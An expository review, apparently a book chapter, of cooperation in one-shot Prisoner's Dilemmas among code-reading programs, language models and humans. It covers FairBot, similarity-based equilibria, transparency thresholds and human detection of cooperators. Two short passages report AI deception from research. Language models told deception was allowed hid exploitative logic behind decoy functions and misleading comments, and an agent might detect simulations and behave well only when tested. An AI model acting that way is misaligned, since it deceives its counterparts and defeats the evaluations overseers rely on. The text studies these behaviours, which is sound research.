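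Two designers might each choose a sensible program and still fail to cooperate because their programs are of different kinds. Oesterheld checked whether the main candidates cooperate with each other. One candidate, from Critch and colleagues and here called the implication program, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. Two copies of it can cooperate without Löb's theorem because they make the same move, so the implication is trivially true.

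With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the results are:

| Program | Mutual cooperation with | Payoff against an unconditional cooperator | Payoff against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Exact copies only | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | All four programs below CliqueBot | 2 | 1 |
| Implication program | All four programs below CliqueBot | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | All four programs below CliqueBot | 3 | 1 |
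| ε-grounded program | All four programs below CliqueBot | 2 | 1 − ε |

Any two of the last four programs are also an equilibrium, as long as ε is low enough to deter defection.

FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded program, even though that program does no logical reasoning. Suppose it is provable that the ε-grounded program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then cooperates. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates too. So if its cooperation is provable, it does cooperate, and Löb's theorem then implies that its cooperation is provable.

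PrudentBot must be adjusted to cooperate with the ε-grounded program, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and so fails a strict test of always defecting against it. If ε is 0.1, PrudentBot has to accept opponents that defect against DefectBot 90% of the time. A stricter PrudentBot would defect, and the ε-grounded program would then cooperate only 10% of the time. PrudentBot would average 1.2 and its opponent 0.9, while mutual cooperation would give each of them 2.

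Designers therefore do not have to agree on a text or even a method, which is a big improvement on CliqueBot. But theorists designed all these programs to cooperate, so their success does not show that two arbitrary designers would succeed.

### How far this recreates repeated play

Simulation recreates a repeated game inside a single play. A program can run the other program, record how it behaves, and respond with its own move. The other program's text identifies it, and with only two players the response affects nobody else. Unlike in a real repeated game, all but one of the rounds are simulated. If Rose submits a program that always defects, Bill's program can discover this and defect in the only round that counts, whereas in a real repeated game Bill would have had to lose a round to find out.

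FairBot deters defection however large T is, because it cooperates only with a program that is certain to cooperate. Its proofs don't recreate a repeated game, since there are no earlier rounds to learn from and no chance of another round, so it has no threshold that depends on the payoffs. By contrast, if T rises from 3 to 3.8 while the other payoffs stay the same, the ε-grounded program needs an ε of 0.1 or less. If T reaches 4, no positive ε will deter a program that occasionally defects.

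FairBot requires that somebody can prove things about the other program. Cooper and colleagues point out that this may be impossible if that program is a large neural network. Simulation requires only that one program can run the other and that the other can't tell a simulation from the real encounter. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent might find an experiment that reveals the difference, and could then cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real encounter.

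A player that reads another's code may also settle for an informed guess about what it will do, which is useful but falls short of proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The best model correctly predicted 88% of the time whether a strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator.

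Above all, the text that a program reads must be the text that decides its opponent's move. A charity could publish the code that allocates its donations so that a donor's program can respond to it, but this works only if the charity then follows the code. If Bill can show Rose's program a FairBot and send a defector to make the exchange, he gets both caps. To reassure her, he would have to give up the power to change his mind, and Rose would have to be able to check that he had done so. He would not have to reveal everything about himself, since a player can prove that he has no plan to cheat without revealing his bank password.

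## Seeing or understanding the other player only in part

FairBot works only if it has its opponent's whole program and can prove what that program will do. Most players have less information. Rose's program might learn only how similar Bill's program is to its own, perhaps because both came from the same supplier. It might get unreliable evidence about which rule Bill's program follows. Or it might have Bill's full program but misread it.

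Gauthier argued that cooperation could be rational even when players knew each other imperfectly, as long as cooperators found each other several times as often as defectors fooled them. But he took these probabilities as given. They depend on what a player can observe, and on whether the other player can act differently without changing what the first player observes.

### Playing against a copy

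Suppose Rose's program learns that Bill's is an exact copy, and that neither uses randomness. Two identical programs with identical information make the same move. They can both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each, but neither can get 3. So it seems each should cooperate.

Causal decision theorists reject this. They hold that the rational choice is the one with the best effects, and since a player's move has no effect on the copy's move, the usual argument for defecting still applies. Evidential decision theorists judge a choice by what a player should expect after learning that they have made it. They recommend cooperating, because it is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, also supports cooperating, because it treats the player as choosing the output of a procedure that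 both copies run.

The evidential argument also covers near-copies. If the other player makes the same move as you with probability s, your expected payoff is 2s if you cooperate and s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s if you defect, so cooperating does better when s is more than 3/4. A causal theorist would defect however similar the players are, because defecting gains 1 point however likely the other player is to cooperate.

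Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that this closely resembles Newcomb's problem. A predictor with an excellent record offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. If it predicted that you would take only the closed box, it put $1 million inside; otherwise it left that box empty. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave richer. Philosophers have argued about the right choice since Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969.

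A designer can avoid the argument if the programs can observe how similar they are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, therefore analyse the game from the point of view of the people who submit the programs. Rose has an ordinary causal reason to submit a program that cooperates with similar ones, because if she submits something else, Bill's program will detect a bigger difference and may defect. She has no such reason if Bill's program can't detect a change in hers. Even if he has submitted a copy of her program, she then does best to replace her own with one that defects.

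### One number for how different two programs are

In this model, each program receives a single number that measures how different the two programs are, and then chooses a move. The number might come from a mediator who wants to help the players cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest that agents might see that the same code base produced them both.

The simplest program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than a threshold and defects otherwise. If Rose and Bill may submit only programs of this kind, the natural measure of difference is the distance between their thresholds. Each program receives that distance plus its own random error, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

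Suppose Rose chooses a threshold of 0.5 and Bill chooses 0.75, so the distance is 0.25. Rose's program cooperates if its error is at most 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time. Bill's cooperates if its error is at most 0.5, which happens half the time. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does. A player's expected payoff is therefore their own chance of defecting plus twice the other's chance of cooperating. Rose expects 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, and Bill expects 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

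If both choose a threshold of 1, the distance is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and get 2. Now let Rose lower her threshold by a small amount d. The distance becomes d. Her program cooperates only if its error is at most 1 − 2d, because the number it receives has gone up by d and its threshold has gone down by d. Bill's program, whose threshold has not moved, cooperates if its error is at most 1 − d. Rose's expected payoff is

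2d + 2(1 − d) = 2.

She defects twice as often as Bill does, but she gains twice as much from his cooperation as she loses by cooperating, so she is no better off. If she lowers her threshold by more than a half, she is worse off. Raising it doesn't help either, because she already always cooperates and Bill would start to defect.

Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but a weak one. When mutual cooperation pays 2 and defecting alone pays 3, Rose is indifferent to lowering her threshold, so cooperation can gradually break down. She would gain by lowering it if the payoffs were 1.9 and 2.9, and lose if they were 3 and 4. If she lowers it to 0.9, her payoff stays at 2, but Bill's falls to 1.7. He can raise his payoff to 1.9 by moving to 0.9 himself, and then either of them can lower their threshold again. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and so is any pair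 of thresholds at or below 0, where both programs always defect.

Even so, this is much less brittle than CliqueBot, because programs with thresholds of 1 and 0.9 still cooperate 90% and 80% of the time.

### Noise and faked likeness

In this model, a noisier signal doesn't make cooperation harder as long as the noise keeps the same shape. If the random error is ten times as large, Rose and Bill can make their thresholds ten times as large and get exactly the same payoffs. This requires that they can spread their programs over as wide a scale as they like, which a measure of likeness with a fixed maximum would not allow.

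The shape of the noise matters more. Full cooperation is impossible in equilibrium if the error has no upper limit, because only a program that ignores the signal can then be sure to cooperate, and the best reply to such a program is to defect.

Partial cooperation is still possible, for example when the error follows a bell curve. If Rose lowers her threshold slightly, her program stops cooperating in two neighbouring slices of the error's range, while Bill's stops only in the upper one. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she gains if the error is more likely to fall in the lower slice, as it is whenever the threshold is above the curve's peak. In equilibrium the two thresholds must therefore be equal and no higher than the peak. Half of the curve lies below its peak, so each program cooperates at most half the time, and each player averages at most 1.5.

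More noise does hurt if a player can use it to pass for a copy. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a variant in which players try to force the reading to zero and sometimes succeed. Suppose a program that always defects succeeds with probability f. Against a partner that cooperates with copies, it gets 3 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, an average of 1 + 2f. Honest cooperation gets 2, so the deception is better only if f is above 1/2. The ε-grounded program had the same limit because it too sometimes cooperated without checking.

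### Which bargains likeness can support

With a suitable signal, likeness can support every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows for programs that read each other in full. The signal needs only two values, 0 if both players have submitted the agreed programs and 1 if either has submitted anything else. Each program punishes the other when it receives a 1. But this signal hardly measures likeness, because the agreed programs can behave differently. For example, it can support a deal in which Rose always cooperates and Bill cooperates two-thirds of the time.

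Under a more natural measure of similarity, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for symmetric games in which the effects of the two moves add up, as they do with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their main conditions are that the measure is the same for both players and that no program counts as more similar to a given program than its own copy does. Suppose Bill were doing better than Rose. Roughly, she could submit a copy of his program, and the two copies would be at least as cooperative towards each other as the original pair and would earn equal payoffs. The full proof must also handle programs that are less generous to similar opponents than to different ones. Under these conditions, relying on similarity removes the unequal bargains that full transparency permits, such as the one that gave Rose 2.4 and Bill 1.2.

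The requirement to treat both players alike matters because the player with the worse information would otherwise come out ahead. If Bill's program occasionally fails to recognise a copy while Rose's never does, Bill sometimes defects by mistake, and Rose's program has no way to respond.

### Learning to cooperate with similar players

Players gain little from an equilibrium they never find. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each move was a function that turned ten numbers into three. A player cooperated to the extent that its function was close to one target function, and defected to the extent that it was close to another. Each player scored −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. The networks received a noisy measure of how different they were from each other, and took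 turns adjusting themselves to do better against the other's current settings.

Networks that started from random settings generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. This happened because the situation was again a stag hunt, where cooperating with similar players benefits a player only if the other player is already doing it. A network was also very unlikely to find by chance a function that cooperated, let alone one that cooperated only when the difference was small.

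Before the two networks met, the researchers then trained each one separately to score well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. In all 28 runs, this produced networks that cooperated when the difference was small and moved towards defection as it grew. When these networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem about equal payoffs.

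The networks cooperated almost fully right after the preparation, then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. A training method that accounts for how the opponent will learn also produced some cooperation, but less reliably. In these experiments, cooperation based on likeness could partly survive further selfish learning, but selfish learning did not produce it.

### A blurred view of the other program's rule

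A player may have evidence about the other's rule itself. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief, a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but other programs may produce the same one.

A program designed to read its opponent's text needs a new rule when it has only a list of possible opponents and their probabilities. The simplest rule is to decide what to do against each candidate as if it were certainly the opponent, then add up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with. The program cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold, called its caution. Suppose Rose submits a version of DUPOC, the program that defects unless it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. It believes there is a 70% chance that its opponent is another DUPOC and a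 30% chance that it is a program that always defects. Rose's program cooperates if its caution is 0.7 or less. DUPOC is no longer safe from exploitation, because its proofs are about the programs on the list and the real opponent may be the defector.

More information does not necessarily make cooperation possible. Suppose Rose and Bill are both going to cooperate, and Rose can switch to a program that defects but leaves Bill's program with the same belief. His program has the same input, so it still cooperates, and she gets 3. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such undetectable changes, equilibria in which nobody randomises can have only the outcomes they have in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means mutual defection.

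This holds even if Bill's program has a great deal of information about Rose's, such as who wrote it, which language it is in, and how it behaved in a thousand trials. If her program can distinguish the real encounter from the trials, she can change what it does in the real one without affecting any of this evidence. Discrimination is beneficial only if the signal changes when the conduct that matters changes. Knowing only that both programs came from the same supplier is therefore not enough if customers can alter the settings.

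### The threshold in transparency

To find out how much transparency is enough, Duclaux and colleagues ran calculations with the same eight programs and payoffs as in their simulations of full transparency. They measured transparency as the average share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. At 0 the signal gives no information about the opponent, and at 1 it identifies the opponent. Picking out one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a signal with a transparency of 0.5 gives as much information as one and a half answers.

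They blurred the signal in two ways. Behavioural signals confuse programs that make the same moves against most opponents. Syntactic signals confuse programs whose code has a similar structure. For each level of caution, they looked for the lowest transparency at which some equilibrium was fully cooperative:

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
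| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and one exists at every higher level. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout.

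More cautious programs need a clearer signal to cooperate, because a blurred belief always assigns some probability to programs that don't deserve cooperation. At a caution of 1, any such probability rules out cooperation, so cooperation requires full transparency.

The simulations of selection, which again started from random mixtures of the eight programs, showed the same thresholds. Every population ended in full cooperation at or above the threshold, and populations nearly always ended in mutual defection below it. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where populations never settled and about a fifth of encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

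The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs in the library, so they should not be taken as general facts about the Prisoner's Dilemma. They are sharp partly because the model represents ignorance as a fixed belief about each opponent, and a program's response flips once enough of that belief falls on acceptable candidates. Gauthier's cooperators, by contrast, might recognise the same person one day and misread him the next. All the programs in a calculation were equally cautious, so the results do not show how much caution a designer should choose.

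The single threshold also depends on the assumption that certain proofs about failed searches are too long to find, which is an unsolved question. If they are short enough, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution some separate ranges of low transparency do too, with ranges that don't lead to cooperation between them and the high range. It is safer to conclude that clearer signals generally favoured cooperation than that there is one critical amount of knowledge.

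The amount of noise matters here because designers have to choose from a fixed library, and a noisy signal can leave them with no program that tells cooperators from defectors well enough. It made no difference in the similarity model, where designers could adjust their thresholds continuously to suit the signal.

### Reading code without proving anything

A player may also see the other's full program but have no proof of what it does. Language models can read programs in this way. In a test by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, models from 2025 had to predict whether a program would keep cooperating with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, depended little on helpful names, as its accuracy fell only from 88% to 84% when the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Weaker models needed to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, scored 40% when it had to answer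 at once and 80% when it could reason first. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

These figures do not directly measure how well a player can discriminate between other players. An unconditional cooperator and an imitator both pass the test, so a player who relied on it could not tell them apart. The programs also came from a public library, and nobody had written them to mislead a reader.

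Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had two copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Axelrod's payoffs, or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other. A program could read its opponent's current code while it played. Before writing its next program, each copy could also study its opponent's last one and the results so far.

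The researchers told some models simply to maximise their score. Others were told to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deceit, though they could defend themselves. The rest could mislead their opponents when it helped. Every type did best against the cooperative one, which the other two exploited moderately. The deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents.

When models exploited an opponent, they usually started from a weakness in its previous program. In one Coin Game, a deceptive model found that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule. It planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply, and to hide this behind a decoy function and comments describing a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program made the prediction but left out the decoy. Only the deceptive models used such tricks with any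 frequency.

In a calculation of which types would spread, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

This design is very different from single play. Each contest had repeated stages and each stage had repeated rounds, so a model could punish a defection both in later rounds and in later stages. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, because they had little need to read it once they had a record of past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs also became simpler, and the models settled on variants of Tit for Tat.

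In a smaller experiment with the same problem, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs even if their texts were not identical. Over ten pairings of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The instructions suggested Tit for Tat as a fallback, which would also keep cooperation going once it had started, so the programs may not have recognised each other. If they did, this would be an improvement on CliqueBot, because the two programs in each pairing had no chance to agree on a text. A single round would have been a better test of recognition.

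### Strategies in plain language

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, removed both the code and the history. Each strategy is a short document in ordinary English. In each encounter, one player, the dictator, decides whether to share 60 units equally or take them all. The other player, the recipient, has no choice to make. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides how the dictator's strategy requires it to treat that recipient. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself.

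A pair of dictator games with the roles reversed has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, although a single dictator game is not one. Glass calculates value as the logarithm of one plus the amount received, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Over the two encounters, each player gets a total of 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one takes, he gets 7.55 and the other gets 3.43.

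Nine strategies took part:

| Strategy | Shares with | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | anyone who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators, unless they are too generous to others | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | anyone who would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | strategies with a norm of reciprocity | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
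| Universalizability | strategies whose copies would cooperate with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | strategies that really respond to the recipient | 52.86 |
| Generous | everybody | 48.08 |
| Selfish | nobody | 40.43 |

Mirror, which is Gauthier's rule, won. The strategy that Glass calls the conditional cooperator behaved more like Danielson's rule, because it took from Generous, which shares no matter what others do.

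Every strategy except Generous took from Selfish. The coalition and Chivalry, which judged recipients by how they treated third parties, did most of the other taking. The coalition took from Generous and from others that it judged too soft. Most of its victims still shared with it, but Chivalry, which protects unconditional cooperators, refused to. The coalition took in five more encounters than Mirror did and gained about 0.68 each time, but it lost 3.43 because Chivalry didn't share, slightly more than those gains combined. Chivalry also took from the conditional cooperator to punish it for taking from Generous, even though the conditional cooperator was willing to share with Chivalry.

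Danielson's argument for exploiting unconditional cooperators left out such protectors. Glass calculates that with these payoffs exploitation is worthwhile only if there are more than about five victims for every protector. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is two, because defecting gains a player 1 point and losing another player's cooperation takes away 2.

The protectors do not always survive, though. In simulations with strong selection, about 80% of starting populations ended up divided equally among Mirror, the coalition and the conditional cooperator, and Generous almost disappeared. In the other 20%, both Chivalry and Generous survived. This outcome requires sharing to give the recipient at least four times what the dictator gives up. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the recipient gains only twice as much, and in that range Glass found a single cooperative outcome, in which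 Mirror was the most common strategy.

Two other language models judged the same 81 encounters and agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of them. The disagreements all concerned borderline cases, such as whether a strategy was too soft on exploiters. When two Mirrors meet, their rules allow either both to share or both to take, and the first model chose sharing. For two FairBots, cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, but here it depended on the model's inclination, and a more suspicious model could have chosen taking.

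Glass's game is much closer to single play than the programming contests are, because no strategy can be judged on its past moves or retaliate in a later round. It is still an easy case for discrimination. The temptation to take is small, and seven of the nine strategies were discriminating. One impartial model also read every strategy, whereas real players would have to read each other, perhaps with unequal skill. The same model carried out the strategies, so nobody could publish a generous one and then follow a selfish one.

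## Single encounters among people: detection, reputation and habit

People who know nothing about each other often cooperate in single-play dilemmas. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) paired 308 people anonymously online and gave each ten cents. Each could transfer any part of the money to their partner, and the researchers multiplied the transfer by a number between 2 and 10. A selfish player would transfer nothing, whatever the multiplier. Only 22% did so, while 52% transferred everything and 19% exactly half.

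People also cooperate when it means giving up more than ten cents. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of $9, $6, $3 and $0, and 66% of participants' choices were cooperative.

The online players had no information about their partners, so they could not have been discriminating between them. But cooperation between strangers who meet in person might depend on detection, if people can tell whom to trust, or on reputation, if others will hear what they did. People might also cooperate out of a habit that benefits them in ordinary life, where they can rarely be sure they will never meet somebody again.

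### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Robert Frank, like Gauthier, believed that people can read each other's dispositions, a view that Binmore criticised. Frank tested it in 1993 with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. They put 99 people into groups of three strangers and let each group talk for half an hour. Everyone knew that a Prisoner's Dilemma would follow, with payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0. Participants could promise to cooperate, but nobody would enforce the promises, so those who planned to defect had reason to seem trustworthy. Each participant then predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

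If three-quarters of people cooperate, somebody who always predicts cooperation is right three-quarters of the time without detecting anything, so accuracy above 50% is not enough to show detection. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) therefore measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a guesser predicts cooperation from somebody who will cooperate, divided by the odds that he predicts it from somebody who will defect. A ratio of 1 means that the guesses are no better than chance.

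Sparks and colleagues ran three similar experiments. The odds ratios were 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00, the first of which is no better than chance. When they combined these with Frank's experiment and two earlier replications, the overall ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. In their third experiment the players learned each other's choices afterwards, so it was less like a single encounter. Without that experiment, the overall ratio is 1.99.

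So people can detect cooperators to some extent, but Gauthier's argument requires a minimum level of accuracy. With these payoffs, the chance p that two cooperators recognise each other must be more than (1 + 1/r) times the chance q that a cooperator mistakenly trusts a defector, where r is the share of conditional cooperators.

Suppose people correctly recognise 80% of cooperators, which is odds of 4 to 1. With an odds ratio of 2.19, the odds of trusting a defector are then 1.83 to 1, so q is about 0.65. Two cooperators recognise each other 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so p is 0.64 and p/q is about 1. It would have to be more than 3 in a population that is half conditional cooperators. Making people more trusting or more suspicious does not help, because p/q cannot exceed about 1.01 with this odds ratio.

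This calculation is a little unfair to the cooperators, because it treats every failure of recognition between them as mutual defection. If one-sided mistakes count too, as Franssen proposed, the chance of recognising a single cooperator replaces p, and the threshold stays the same. The ratio becomes 0.8/0.65, or about 1.24. In the half-and-half population, a conditional cooperator averages about 1.08 and a defector 1.65. The ratio could rise towards 2.19 if people trusted almost nobody, but even that falls short of the 2.5 needed when two-thirds of the population cooperates conditionally. Sparks and colleagues found that people instead predict cooperation too often.

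People who know each other well might predict each other's choices better than strangers do, but the evidence is limited. In one of the earlier replications, the few participants who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly. In Sparks's first experiment, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

### Small talk and short videos

Frank's participants knew about the game while they were talking and could make promises about it. Manson and colleagues point out that this changes the task from detecting defectors to detecting liars. They put 105 students in groups of three same-sex strangers and let them chat for ten minutes before announcing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each student chose how to play towards each of the other two and then guessed the other two's choices.

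The students got 109 of 206 guesses right, against 108 expected by chance. They could hardly blame the other players for being erratic, since more than 90% of them made the same choice towards both partners. Something about these people was stable enough to predict, but a ten-minute conversation did not reveal it. The students did consistently expect others to behave as they had. In 87% of cases the guess matched the guesser's own move towards that person. (They guessed after moving, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.)

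Manson and colleagues also checked four gestures that an earlier study had linked to selfish play: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. None predicted defection. After controlling for the students' own moves, the researchers found that students expected slightly more cooperation from people who scored high on a measure of callousness and manipulation, perhaps because such people can be charming.

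*Can we see inside?* (Vogt, Efferson and Fehr, 2013) used 60-second videos of people, taken before they played, to test the prediction that evolution should produce reliable outward signs of behaviour in coordination games but not in social dilemmas. In a coordination game, both players gain by choosing the same thing, so a player benefits from letting the other see what he will do, whereas a defector in a social dilemma benefits from hiding it. Sparks and colleagues count this study among those suggesting that people guess others' choices less accurately from videos, or when no game has been announced, than after talking face to face about a game they expect.

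Later results from images are also modest. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, found that raters around the world could predict players' opening moves better than chance from photographs and short videos, though the players were starting a repeated game. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) reached the conclusion in their title, *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*.

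### Signals that defectors can copy

Suppose cooperators smiled in a special way and trusted anyone else who did. A defector who learned the smile would get 3 from each cooperator. As more defectors learned it, q would rise until it equalled p, and the ratio would fall to 1. Cooperators would then do better to ignore the smile. Biologists call such a sign a "green beard", after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help anyone else who has one.

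Frank answered that moral emotions are hard to fake. Sympathy and guilt make people behave generously even when it does not benefit them, and both emotions show on the face. Defectors cannot copy the expression if only people who feel the emotion can produce it.

Manson and colleagues report the objection that it is not enough for the expression to be difficult for defectors now, because any mutation that let a defector produce it as easily as a cooperator would spread. They also mention a less pessimistic possibility, an arms race in which defectors keep getting better at deceiving and everybody else keeps getting more sceptical. This could leave a population with a lot of cooperation and occasional exploitation. The experiments fit that picture fairly well, since people's guesses are somewhat informative, but not enough to make discrimination profitable by itself.

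### Choosing whether to play

Rose might do better if she could refuse to deal with Bill, but she would still need a way to decide when to refuse. John Orbell and Robyn Dawes found one that requires no skill at reading other people.

Orbell and Dawes (1991), in *A "Cognitive Miser" Theory of Cooperators Advantage*, assumed that people predict a stranger's choice by projecting their own. People who intend to cooperate therefore expect cooperation, and are more willing to play than people who intend to defect, who expect defection. Cooperators offer to play and accept offers more often, and under certain conditions this gives them higher average payoffs, even though they cannot tell cooperators from defectors.

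A small calculation shows what the conditions look like. Suppose that half the population are cooperators, that a game takes place only if both people agree to it, and that anybody who does not play gets 1, the same as for mutual defection. Cooperators agree to play 90% of the time and defectors 20%. Two cooperators who meet then play 81% of the time, while a cooperator and a defector play 18% of the time. The cooperator averages

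1 + 0.5 × 0.81 − 0.5 × 0.18 = 1.315,

and the defector averages 1 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 2 = 1.18. In general the cooperators must be more than 1 + 1/r times as willing to play as the defectors. This is Gauthier's threshold again, with willingness to play in place of recognition.

Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, developed the model further and found that the freedom to decline can raise everybody's total earnings and also give intending cooperators a relative advantage. They also found that people identified cooperators no better than the base rate allowed. Manson's students projected in the way the theory requires, but they all had to play, so the cooperators could not benefit from projecting.

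This mechanism's weakness is that it depends on defectors making a mistake. In the example, a defector never gets less than 1 by playing, so he should always agree to play. If all the defectors realised this, they would average 1.9 and the cooperators 0.955. A defector has a reason to stay away only if he expects to meet other defectors and would get more by not playing than from mutual defection.

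When people choose partners after trying to read them, they can do worse than chance. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports that people rejected intending cooperators as partners more often than they rejected intending defectors. This was a surprise, because the errors had been expected to be random.

### A record left with third parties

Bill cannot punish Rose if they never meet again. But Ann may meet Rose next week and may have heard what happened to Bill's cap. If Ann refuses to deal with people who have cheated others, Rose has a reason to treat Bill well.

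In indirect reciprocity, cooperators look at how people have treated others in the past and exclude defectors from the benefits of exchange, according to *Cooperation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Players don't need to read faces or programs, because they can rely on a stranger's record in the same way that a player using Tit for Tat relies on a shared history.

The record has to reach enough people. Let c be what it costs a player to cooperate and b what the other player gains from it. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, c is 1 and b is 2. Suppose that everybody else cooperates except with people they know to have defected, and let k be the chance that a player knows a stranger's record. If Rose does the same as everyone else, she gains b and loses c in each encounter, for a total of b − c above the payoff for mutual defection. If she always defects, only the people who don't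 know her record cooperate with her, so she gains (1 − k)b on average. Cooperating is better when

b − c > (1 − k)b,

which simplifies to k > c/b.

So the chance of knowing a reputation must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 1/2 with these payoffs. Two players in the repeated game need the same chance of another round, because in both cases a defector gains c now and risks losing b later.

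The requirement is stricter when many people already defect, because discriminators waste help on defectors whose records they don't know. If a share r of the population discriminates and everybody else defects, k must exceed 1/(1 + r). This threshold is about 67% when half the population discriminates and about 91% when a tenth does.

The record also needs to include something about the people a player defected against. Suppose Rose refuses to cooperate with a man who cheated Ann. If a third person hears only that Rose defected, he may refuse to cooperate with her, and she will have lost out by correctly refusing a cheat. But a record is harder to fake than a smile because other people keep it, although a defector can still lie about his past or move to a town where nobody knows him.

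Reputation can therefore support cooperation between strangers who will never meet again, because other people in the community can respond later even though the victim cannot. Rose and Bill play each other only once, but their dealings with the community continue. If nobody will ever find out what Rose did, k is zero and this reason to cooperate disappears.

### Discriminating machines in a human population

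*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models a population of humans and AI agents who play the single-play Prisoner's Dilemma. The humans either cooperate or defect, and they tend to imitate those who earn more. The AI agents have advance information about how each human will behave, for example from the person's reputation, and their strategies never change. "Samaritan" agents cooperate with everybody, while "discriminatory" agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

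The outcome depends on a number, β, that measures how strongly people respond to payoffs when they decide whom to imitate. As β increases from near zero to large values, people go from imitating almost at random to nearly always copying whoever is doing better.

A human who meets a discriminatory agent gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating earns 1 point more. Against anyone else, human or Samaritan, defecting earns 1 point more. Human cooperators therefore earn more than human defectors once discriminatory agents make up more than half the population. With other payoffs, the required share is c/b, the same ratio as for reputation.

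Samaritan agents make defection more profitable, since a defector gets 3 from each of them. But they also set an example. A human defector sometimes copies a Samaritan even though this lowers his payoff, and the Samaritan never copies him back. A discriminatory agent sets no example, because it behaves towards each person exactly as that person behaves. For a very large population with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the equations of Booker and colleagues imply that all the humans end up cooperating if the share of Samaritans is above 1 − e^(−β):

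| Strength of imitation, β | Samaritan agents needed | Discriminatory agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

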